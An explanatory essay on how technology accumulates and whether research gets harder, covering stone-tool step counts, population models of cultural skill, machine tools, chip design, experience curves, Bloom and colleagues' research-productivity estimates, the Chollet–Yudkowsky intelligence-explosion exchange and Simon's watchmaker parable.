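The 2024 study used baselines for the number of steps that toolmakers can manage without cumulative culture. An earlier doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), describes possible sources for such a number. Some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo split, trim and fray a plant stem into a brush to fish for termites, which Paige counts as six steps. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. In one experiment, researchers chipped flakes from randomly chosen points on a core, with no final shape in mind, and the longest sequence had five steps. The baselines in the 2024 study, which also drew on experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers, range from one step to six.

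| Period | Steps per tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The first row comes from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* and the other two from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Scientific American also describes a roughly 10,000-year-old blade from Finland that took 19 steps to make. Tools from the middle period barely exceed the baseline, while many later ones far exceed it. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

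That date depends on how far above the baseline a tool has to be. Paige's thesis put the date at about 1.8 million years ago, when a seven-step recipe first appears in the record, one step longer than the recipe for the chimpanzees' termite brush. In the 2024 paper, a tool has to be significantly more complex than the baseline, which makes the date 1.2 million years later. The baseline may also be too high, because Paige credited the chimpanzees with every step observers had seen in the group, and it may be that no single animal uses all six.

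The record doesn't show steady acceleration either. In the thesis, the longest known recipe grows from two steps 3.3 million years ago to seven steps 1.8 million years ago, nine about 500,000 years ago and 19 about 10,000 years ago. That is roughly three extra steps per million years, then one and a half, then 20. Growth slowed for more than a million years and then became over ten times as fast, so no single growth curve with a constant exponent fits the whole record.

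Part of the late jump may appear because archaeologists have found more from later periods. The thesis has only 12 recipes older than about 770,000 years and 44 younger ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long recipe. Paige first estimated a 90 per cent probability that the speed-up happened between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. He then simulated thousands of datasets that allowed for errors in dates and counts and kept only about three of the younger recipes, to match the sparse early record. The range widened to almost the entire 3.3 million years, although the best-supported dates still fell in the last million.

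The evidence that typical tools became more complex is stronger than the evidence for when the speed-up happened. The median number of steps needed to make a tool was five before 770,000 years ago, ten from then until the end of the last ice age, and 11.5 afterwards. Finding more sites makes a new maximum more likely, but it doesn't by itself raise the median.

Other gaps are harder to correct. The dataset has no sites from South America, Asia or West Africa, and archaeologists tend to describe a handaxe in more detail than a chipped pebble found beside it. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures made before 600,000 years ago might have required cumulative culture and left no trace.

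Even the ranking of early technologies by complexity depends on what researchers count. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares chimpanzee tool use with two human traditions, the simple flaked stones called Oldowan and the later Acheulean, known for its handaxes. Acheulean toolmaking had the deepest nesting of actions within other actions, as when someone prepares an edge to strike a better flake from it, but Oldowan toolmaking had more rules per sequence.

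### Did larger brains drive the change?

Brain size rose from about 450 cubic centimetres 3.3 million years ago to about 1,400 in early modern humans, according to figures Paige cites. At first glance, the advances in tools match this growth. The seven-step recipe appears at about the time of *Homo erectus*, which had a larger brain than earlier species, and the later speed-up happened among ancestors with even larger brains.

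But almost any two quantities that both rise over three million years will appear to match, and this match rests on a handful of changes that nobody can date exactly. Cause and effect could also run in both directions. Stone tools gave early humans access to meat and marrow, and Paige suggests that the extra energy helped to support larger brains. Tools that are hard to learn would in turn have favoured individuals with longer childhoods, who had more time to learn them. Better tools would then have led to better toolmakers, which is a kind of compounding gain, but each round would have taken many generations of natural selection.

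Neanderthals were a separate species with brains about as large as those of modern humans. Their recipes had a median of 10.5 steps, compared with 10 for modern humans before the end of the ice age. This similarity would be expected if brain size sets the level of technology, but also if both species inherited the habit of building on others' work from a common ancestor. Six Neanderthal recipes and 11 modern human ones are also too few to rule out a moderate difference.

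The timing of later changes is harder to explain by brains alone. Some researchers have proposed that a genetic change about 100,000 years ago improved memory or reasoning, and so led to the more varied culture of modern humans. *The acheulean handaxe* objects that signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later at different times in different places. An inherited improvement in the brain should not come and go like this, but a craft can if the few people who know it die before teaching anyone else.

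Over the last 10,000 years, people went from stone blades to steam engines without any comparable growth in the brain, so most of technology's improvement must also have had another cause. A large brain may still have been necessary, because someone has to be able to learn a 15-step recipe before anyone can add a sixteenth step. But that ability doesn't determine how soon someone adds it.

### Knowledge that no one person has

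About 500,000 years ago, people at Boxgrove in England made thin, carefully shaped handaxes. Paige cites research suggesting that a modern person would need more than 100 hours of practice, along with spoken instruction, to learn to make them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes a similar point about stone-tipped spears. Their makers had to prepare the stone, the shaft and an adhesive separately and then join them, which is extremely difficult to learn by watching alone. Techniques with more steps also take longer to learn, and that learning time has since grown to years of schooling.

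People can benefit from a recipe they don't understand. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the example of bitter manioc, a root crop that can release cyanide if cooks don't process it thoroughly. The poison may build up for years before anyone falls ill, so a cook who skips a step will probably notice nothing wrong. She is safer copying her mother's whole routine than testing which steps matter. The routine can contain more knowledge about manioc than either of them has.

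We can't tell from the early archaeological record when this sort of learning began. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had ever lost the craft. An unbroken tradition would leave such a record, but so would a tool simple enough for people to reinvent whenever they needed a sharp edge.

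### Why a small community might lose its skills

If communities store knowledge that individuals lack, the size of a community should affect the quality of its tools. Henrich built a model of this in 2004 to explain a decline in the complexity of Tasmanian culture. According to Cognition and Culture's *Article for December* (2016), the decline began around the end of the last ice age and continued until Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, leaving a small population with nobody else to learn from.

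In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most fall short, but a few, through luck or talent, do better than their teacher. The next generation copies the best of those. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of people who can learn from one another. The constant 0.577 comes from the mathematics of picking the best of many random results. A larger group makes more copies, so its best copy is likely to be better.

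Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. A community of 1,000 people gains about 0.5 units of skill per generation, while a community of 400 loses about 0.4. Skill stays constant at a population of about 616. For an easier craft, with an α of 5, that population is about 83, so the community of 400 would keep its simple tools while its most difficult ones got worse. These changes happen without anyone in the model becoming more or less intelligent. Anthropologists call this the treadmill model because a community has to keep producing good copies to maintain its current level of skill.

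The benefit of adding people shrinks quickly as a population grows. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 adds 0.69 units per generation, and so does going from one million to two million. Better tools could feed more people, who would then improve the tools faster, but the population would have to double each time to raise the speed of improvement by the same amount.

Evidence from real communities is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared the tools that 40 small-scale farming and herding groups used to get food. Larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. This supports the model, but the comparison does not follow the groups over time, and better farming tools may be the reason some of them had grown large. Collard and colleagues also note that earlier tests had given conflicting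 results.

Three years later, Collard joined Vaesen and other colleagues in rejecting both Henrich's model and a 2009 model by Adam Powell and colleagues (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*). Powell's model used population to explain why the more advanced toolmaking of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, began at different times in different regions. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues found no archaeological data showing that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing. They also concluded that the Tasmanian record, which Henrich built his model to explain, contradicts the model's predictions. In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen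 and colleagues (2016) object more generally to the habit of attributing every rise in complexity to population growth and every fall to population decline.

The model's defenders reply that the critics counted the wrong people. N is the number of people who can learn from one another, and a small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a very large network, so a census of the band is a poor measure of N. This is a fair objection to tests that rely on a census, but it also makes the model harder to test, since nobody can count how many people could learn from one another 50,000 years ago. If researchers infer the size of the network from the quality of the tools, they can't also use those tools as evidence that network size matters.

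The result also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* follows the economist Herbert Simon in measuring it by how strongly the parts of a technique depend on one another. By that standard, striking a flake involves six nested levels of action in the late Acheulean and four in the Oldowan. In the models, population size has much less influence when complexity is defined this way than when it means the number of elements.

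Laboratory experiments can fix a group's size in advance, which rules out the possibility that better tools made the group grow, but their results also conflict. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites studies in which larger or partially connected groups were more likely to build on earlier solutions. In an experiment by Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, larger groups did no better, though the researchers caution in *Reply to Martens* (2019) that larger populations may still help when other conditions are present. For example, they had deliberately prevented people from choosing whom to copy based on who that person was. In Henrich's model, larger groups benefit because people copy the most skilled person, so a group that can't easily identify its experts may gain little from having more of them.

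### Can a device improve if nobody understands it?

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. They asked people to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as quickly as possible. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the set-up. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that the participant can move. Five people take part in turn, like five generations, and each receives the previous person's results.

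The wheel is a good choice because the physics is simple but not obvious. Moving the weights towards the hub helps the wheel gain speed, because less of its energy goes into spinning them. Raising one weight so the wheel starts slightly top-heavy can also help, because the weight gives the wheel an extra push as it falls forward. Someone could find a good arrangement by trial and error without noticing either effect.

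The wheels became faster along the chains, but the participants did not understand them any better. The review of laboratory studies concludes that people can improve a technology by copying whatever has worked best so far, even if they are wrong about why it worked.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a random change to the wheel has a one in ten chance of making it faster. A person who makes five attempts has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one improvement. If five people in a row make five attempts each, each starting from the best wheel so far, the chain has a 93 per cent chance. One person who made all 25 attempts would have the same chance, but people can make only a limited number of attempts in a lifetime, while a chain can continue for as long as someone remembers the best result.

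François Osiurak and colleagues replied that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects act on one another, still matters. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* contrasts the finding that understanding may not be necessary with a second study that used the same set-up, in which understanding how the device worked did help people improve it. These results are compatible, since understanding can speed up progress without being essential to it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which people made baskets for the first time, and some improved their designs over several attempts without learning from others. The researchers think this required reasoning about cause and effect. Such reasoning also allows someone who finds a discarded tool beside the remains of a meal to work out how to make another,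 as long as the tool is simple.

Understanding helps more when people can make only a few attempts. Suppose it doubles the chance that each change to the wheel is useful, from 10 to 20 per cent. Over five attempts, a person's chance of finding an improvement rises from 41 to 67 per cent. Over 25 attempts, it rises only from 93 per cent to more than 99. The wheel experiment therefore favours blind copying more than many real problems do, because a bad wheel does little harm. A shipbuilder who learned only from sinkings would lose too many ships and sailors to continue.

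Understanding also helps when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can follow a recipe without knowing why it works, but argues that they need the reasons to adapt it. A family that moves to a region where the manioc contains less cyanide could keep up the whole detoxification routine for generations, while a cook who knew about the poison could work out which steps to drop.

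## Do better tools make the next improvement easier or harder?

Copying and understanding both help people keep an improvement, but the next one may still take more effort than the last. People tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves harder ones for later. Better tools save work on the next job, but progress speeds up only if that saving outweighs the growing difficulty.

### How machine tools made better machine tools

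Machine tools are powered machines that shape metal, and engineers use them to make the parts of better machine tools. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, praised a 50-inch-wide steam-engine cylinder for being accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling, somewhat under a tenth of an inch. By the 1850s Joseph Whitworth had a machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch.

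Around 1800, Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, took one of the largest steps with a lathe for cutting screws. A lathe spins a piece of metal while a cutter shaves it. Many turners still held the cutter by hand, so the evenness of a thread depended on how steadily they held it. Maudslay clamped the cutter in a sliding holder and used a long screw, the lead screw, to push it along. Gears connected the lead screw to the spindle that turned the metal. If the lead screw moves the cutter a tenth of an inch per turn but turns half as fast as the metal, the new thread advances a twentieth of an inch per turn. By changing the gears, a turner could cut many different threads with one lead screw.

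Such a lathe also copies the lead screw's errors, so making better screws requires another source of accuracy, such as averaging. Maudslay made a fine screw with 50 threads to the inch that ran in a foot-long nut, which gripped 600 threads at once. If the errors in the threads are independent, the average error of 600 threads is about a twenty-fourth of a typical single error. Errors that build up along the screw do not cancel, and toolmakers had to correct those separately. Maudslay checked the results with a bench micrometer that could measure to about a ten-thousandth of an inch.

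Whitworth, who worked for Maudslay in the 1820s, promoted a way of making flat plates without a flat plate to copy. A worker coats one plate with coloured paste, rubs it against another, and scrapes away the high spots that the paste marks. Two plates can fit each other and still be curved, if one bulges where the other is hollow. A third plate reveals the curve, because three plates fit in all three pairings only if they are flat. If A bulges and both B and C fit it, B and C are both hollow and do not fit each other.

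Toolmakers used flat plates as a reference for making straighter slides, which helped them cut more accurate screws. Whitworth's measuring machine used such a screw, with 20 threads to the inch. A wheel with 200 teeth turned the screw, and a second wheel, marked with 250 divisions, moved the first by one tooth per turn. Turning the second wheel by one division therefore moved the end of the screw by 1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250 of an inch, or one millionth of an inch. Whitworth also made matched plugs and rings as gauges for ordinary workshops. These let a worker feel a difference too small to see, because a plug that fits its ring tightly becomes loose if it is a ten-thousandth of an inch smaller.

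Each step helped with the next, but the remaining errors became harder to remove. A steel bar a yard long grows by about four ten-thousandths of an inch when it warms by one degree Celsius. Anyone measuring it to a ten-thousandth of an inch has to keep its temperature steady to within about a quarter of a degree. At a millionth of an inch, the limit is about a four-hundredth of a degree, and the warmth of a hand is enough to spoil the result. Nobody recorded how many hours engineers spent on each gain, so this history shows that tools helped to improve tools, but not whether each improvement took less work than the one before.

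### How computers came to design computers

Chip design is a more recent case of the same loop. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches in its circuits, and people drew its layout by hand. A modern processor can have tens of billions. At one transistor a minute, a person could draw 2,300 in about five working days, but 50 billion would take about 400,000 years.

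Engineers now describe what the circuit should do in a language that resembles computer code. One program turns the description into a network of simple logic circuits, another places them on the chip, and a third routes the wires. Other programs estimate how quickly signals will arrive and check that the factory can make the shapes. If a check fails, the engineers change the description or the settings and run the programs again. They do this work on computers that contain earlier chips, so faster chips help engineers design later ones.

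The work of laying out a chip also grows faster than the chip itself. There are about 3.6 million ways to place 10 blocks in 10 positions, and about 2.4 billion billion ways to place 20 blocks in 20. A computer that is twice as fast makes little difference to such a search, so designers need programs that find a good layout without trying every one.

Checking has the same difficulty. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Design software can instead prove that two descriptions of a circuit always give the same answer. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it got some divisions slightly wrong, because a table inside the chip had missing entries. Intel set aside 475 million dollars to deal with the mistake, and chip companies came to rely more on mathematical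 proof.

### What happens without the stepping stones?

Simulations let researchers rerun the development of technology without a particular step, which historians cannot do to test, for example, whether the lathe needed flat plates. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated inventions as logic circuits. Nearly all their experiments began with a single component, a NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only if both are 1. The program also had a list of needs for the circuits to meet, such as reversing a signal, comparing two numbers or adding them.

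At each step, the program picked up to 12 components at random, wired them together and tested the result. It kept a new circuit that came closer than any existing one to meeting one of the needs, or that did the same job with fewer parts. The program could then use each circuit it kept as a single component in later inventions.

The largest success was a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are more than 10^177,554 different functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring would have almost no chance of finding this one directly. With a short list of needs that led towards addition, the program found it within 64,000 steps. Arthur and Polak then removed one need from the list, the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. After a million steps, the program had not found a circuit that could add even two 2-bit numbers.

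Intermediate needs greatly reduce the number of attempts an invention takes, because the inventor can keep each correct choice and move on to the next. Suppose an invention requires three correct choices, each with a one in 100 chance. If only the finished invention is useful, finding it takes about a million random attempts on average. If each correct choice is useful on its own, finding all three takes about 300.

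The program also tended to find useful circuits in clusters. Soon after finding a circuit for OR, which gives 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. These clusters resemble the bursts Hanson described, in which tools improve one another quickly for a while.

A larger library of components did not always make the next invention easier. With the full list of needs, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder, because the program spent much of its time on circuits that did not help with addition. A larger library contains more useful combinations, but also far more useless ones to test. There are 120 ways to choose three components from ten, and 161,700 ways to choose three from 100.

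The simulation probably exaggerates how much inventors depend on an immediate use for each part. Its program combines components at random, while an engineer who wants an 8-bit adder can work out that full adders would help and build one before anyone needs it. Arthur and Polak also chose needs that build on one another in regular patterns. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. Intermediate needs therefore help only if meeting them produces parts that are useful for later ones, and the simulation doesn't show how often this happens with real technologies.

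### The experience curve

For many products, the record of costs is much better than the record of inventions. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This pattern is called the experience curve, or Wright's law:

c = c₁x^(−b)

Here c is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, x is the total number made so far, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

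Suppose the first unit of a product costs £1,000 and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent, so b is about 0.32. The second unit costs £800, the fourth £640 and the eighth £512. The thousandth costs about £108, and the next 20 per cent saving requires another thousand units. The millionth costs about £12, and the same percentage saving then requires another million units.

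Moore's law gives a different explanation for falling costs. It originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years. In the general version, the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year, however much of it people make.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these and other formulas on 62 technologies, including aluminium, transistors, solar panels and beer, using records that covered 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened later.

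Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. A third formula, which used only the amount produced each year, did worse over short periods. This suggests that past production helps predict costs, even apart from the savings from running a larger factory.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10 per cent a year and the total number ever made grows by 40 per cent a year. The total doubles about every two years, and the cost falls by about 20 per cent in that time. These figures fit both Moore's law, with a fall of 10 per cent a year, and Wright's law, with a fall of 20 per cent per doubling. In general, if costs fall exponentially at rate m and total production grows exponentially at rate g, the exponent b in Wright's law equals m/g. Nagy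 and colleagues found that this formula, which the economist Devendra Sahal had proposed earlier, closely matched their data.

So a good fit to Wright's law does not prove that production causes costs to fall. Costs may fall because workers learn by making more units, but a product that becomes cheaper for some other reason also attracts more buyers, which raises production. Technologies whose production collapsed would help separate these explanations, but the data contained few examples.

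Forecasts also become much less certain further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used solar-power costs up to 2009 to predict that home systems would produce electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Neither law includes the amount of research behind the savings, so a steady decline in cost can hide research that is becoming much harder. Suppose ten engineers cut the cost of a battery by 10 per cent this year, and ten years later it takes 40 engineers to cut it by another 10 per cent. The cost curve is equally smooth in both periods, but each engineer contributes a quarter as much in the second.

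### More researchers for the same growth

To find out whether research has become harder, economists need to count the researchers as well as the results. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for several industries and for the American economy. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year and later 200 researchers raise them by 2 per cent a year, research productivity has halved.

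Research spending covers equipment as well as people, so Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing that spending by the pay of highly educated workers. A billion dollars counts as 10,000 "effective researchers" if such workers earn 100,000 dollars. This also allows for differences in talent, to the extent that less able researchers earn less. The table gives some results from the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

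| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining that growth took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell 8-fold on the narrowest measure of the whole industry's research and 26-fold on the broadest. Counting only Intel's research would give a 347-fold fall, which is misleading because Intel accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

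The crop figures in the table cover only research on seeds. If research on pests and weeds also counts, research productivity falls by a factor of 12 for corn and about 4 for wheat, but rises for cotton. Yields of the four crops in the study (corn, wheat, cotton and soybeans) roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

Medicine needs other measures of success, because life expectancy tends to rise by a fixed number of years per decade rather than by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved each year, and for diseases they compared years of life saved with the number of scientific publications. Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell, which shows that progress in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years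 of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006.

Growth per unit of research effort has also fallen across the whole economy, so new fields have not made up for the decline in old ones. Steam power may run out of improvements and engineers may move on to electricity and then to computers, but the figures for the whole economy already include growth from new products. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of the 41-fold fall, and the rise in research effort accounts for the rest. At the average rate of decline, the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

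Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the study alongside other evidence on the growing cost of research. One possible cause is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age and working in larger teams than before.

### What a doubling of research buys

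The model by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, connects these figures to the growth equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and L is research effort. As before, δ is a researcher's productivity, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

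(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If the technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side must also stay constant. The increase in L^λ then has to cancel the decrease in A^(−β), which requires:

λ × growth of L = β × growth of A

Rearranging gives the return to research:

return to research = growth of A / growth of L = λ/β

When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative research effort eventually grows at the same rate. The ratio is therefore the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Economists can calculate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, which is useful because they disagree about the value of λ.

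| Area | Growth of the technology per year | Growth of effort per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| US economy | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.35 |
| Corn seed | about 1.5% | 7.8% | about 0.2 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Yet each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, compared with only about a third of a doubling in the productivity of the economy. Chip research became harder so quickly because companies did so much of it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept spending because better chips were useful almost everywhere.

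In the model, "harder" can also mean either that a given research force produces less percentage growth or that it adds less in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for chips if λ is 1, so the exponent on A is 0.8. Because the exponent is above 0, better chips raised the number of transistors that a given research force could add each year, but the increase was too small to maintain the same percentage growth because the exponent is below 1. For the whole economy, β is 3.4 and the exponent is −2.4, so a given research force achieves less as technology improves, even in absolute terms.

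The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, as research increased. With these values, it would still have grown about a thousandfold if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, but its growth rate would have fallen from 35 to about 9 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude from this evidence that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady growth requires ever more research.

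A growing technology can also add to research effort by earning money for research or by doing part of the work. In Jones's model, growth speeds up if a one per cent improvement in the technology raises research effort by more than 1/r per cent, where r is the return to research. To reach that threshold, each doubling in the number of transistors on a chip would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent, while each doubling of productivity in the whole economy would have to increase it more than sevenfold. The return matters so much in AI research because the technology may be able to do the researchers' work.

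### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort with percentage growth, a choice that critics have questioned. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. After 25 doublings, the next doubling of a chip's density means adding over 30 million times as many transistors as the first one did, so it is not surprising that more people are needed. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that each effective researcher added to a chip per year rose about 165,000-fold.

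Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The percentage measure still suits their purpose, because many economic models assume that a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing exponentially. It is also the right measure for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise. But it cannot show that today's researchers are less productive in every sense.

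Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that slower growth does not have to mean fewer ideas. A company may invent as much as before while regulation, weak competition or another obstacle keeps its inventions from raising output. To separate invention from its effect on growth, they matched American patents to census records of private companies from 1977 to 2021. They then compared research spending with patents, and patents with growth.

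Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Measures that give more weight to influential patents rose both overall and among listed companies. A one per cent increase in a company's research spending went with about 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and about 0.48 per cent more at the end.

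The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Companies whose patents increased faster tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. Growth from other causes declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest this may be because companies now benefit less from ideas developed by others.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because companies do not patent everything they discover and patent offices can change their standards. Fort and colleagues reduce the problem of changing standards by comparing companies within the same five-year period, and the steady link between patents and growth is some evidence that patents have not become worthless. But ideas that nobody patents could still be getting harder to find.

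These results weaken the estimates for companies and the whole economy more than those for chips and corn, because the company and economy estimates infer ideas from growth in sales or productivity. A chip's transistor count measures the technology directly, and weak competition cannot explain why it now takes 18 times as much research to raise that count by the same percentage.

### Does exponential effort buy only linear progress?

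François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, uses the growing resources that research requires as an argument against such an explosion. He says science already improves itself, because researchers invent instruments, software and methods and use them to do more research. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers become exponentially faster, yet he sees roughly linear progress. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

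Chollet attributes this to obstacles that grow along with science. The founders of a field make the easiest discoveries. As the field expands, researchers find it harder to keep up with one another, and newcomers have to study longer and specialise more narrowly. He expects a self-improving AI system to meet similar obstacles, so that each advance makes the next harder and progress stays linear.

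Yudkowsky replied the same year. He broadly agreed about recent science and had made a similar observation about the decades before and after 1970 in his 2013 report. But he blamed much of the slowdown on human bureaucracies that obstruct their own work, and did not expect a single, unified AI system to have that problem. He also accepted that physics might be running out of discoveries, but thought present technology was so far from the limits of what physics permits that a capable enough system would still have plenty to improve.

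As with AI scores, whether progress in science looks linear depends on the scale. Transistor counts, for example, have risen exponentially, but the number of times they have doubled has risen linearly. Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics relies on a judgement about which discoveries were important, rather than on a unit of measurement, and the importance of recent discoveries may not be clear yet.

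Even if Chollet is right about the past, his conclusion does not follow from the slowdown alone. In Jones's model, a technology can accelerate while research gets steadily harder, as long as the technology adds enough to research effort. Most of the extra effort in Chollet's examples came from a growing number of human scientists. More efficient AI software can let the same computers run more AI researchers, but better physics does not produce more physicists in this way.

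Yudkowsky's explanation is also incomplete. A single AI system might avoid committees and grant applications, but it would still have to wait for experiments, and the easy discoveries would already have been made. Nobody has measured how much of the fall in research productivity comes from poor organisation and how much from harder problems. If most of it comes from poor organisation, a better-run research system could be much more productive, but this would be a one-off gain unless the system kept getting better at organising itself.

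## What lets a larger number of parts work together?

Bad organisation can waste much of the ability of people in a research group or a workshop. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he has to redo only the sub-assembly he was working on.

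Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Hora needs only ten in a row, and his chance is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. If q is the chance of adding a part without interruption, the average number of attempts to add a part before an assembly of n parts is complete is:

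(1/q^n − 1) / (1 − q)

For Tempus this comes to about 2.3 million. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, and each watch takes 111 assemblies (100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,170. At one part a minute, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours, while Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work, about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated about 4,000 times because he counted only five parts per attempt for Hora, although nine in ten of Hora's attempts reach all ten.

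Engineers call Hora's approach modularity: dividing a system into units that people can build and change with little effect on the others. It takes more work, since Hora has to put 1,110 pieces in place for each watch and Tempus only 1,000. If the chance of an interruption fell below about one in 5,000, Tempus would be faster.

Simon used the story to explain how evolution could produce complicated organisms in the time available. An earlier calculation left out stable intermediate forms and gave times so long that evolution looked improbable. If many sub-assemblies can form at once, the time depends mainly on the number of levels, which is three for 1,000 parts and six for a million. Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously for biology, but Arthur and Polak's simulated circuits also depended on intermediate steps.

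### Why a count of parts is a weak measure

People now build systems with far more parts than Hora's watch. The figures below are approximate.

| Artefact | Parts |
|---|---|
| Stone-tipped spear | 3 or 4 |
| Mechanical watch | over 100 |
| Car | 30,000 |
| Boeing 747 airliner | 6 million |
| Modern processor | tens of billions of transistors |

These counts are a poor guide to how hard it is to make the parts work together. About half of the parts in a 747 are fasteners such as rivets and bolts. Many of the transistors in a processor belong to memory cells, which engineers design once and repeat millions of times. Simon's extreme example is a diamond, which has an enormous number of atoms in one simple, repeating pattern.

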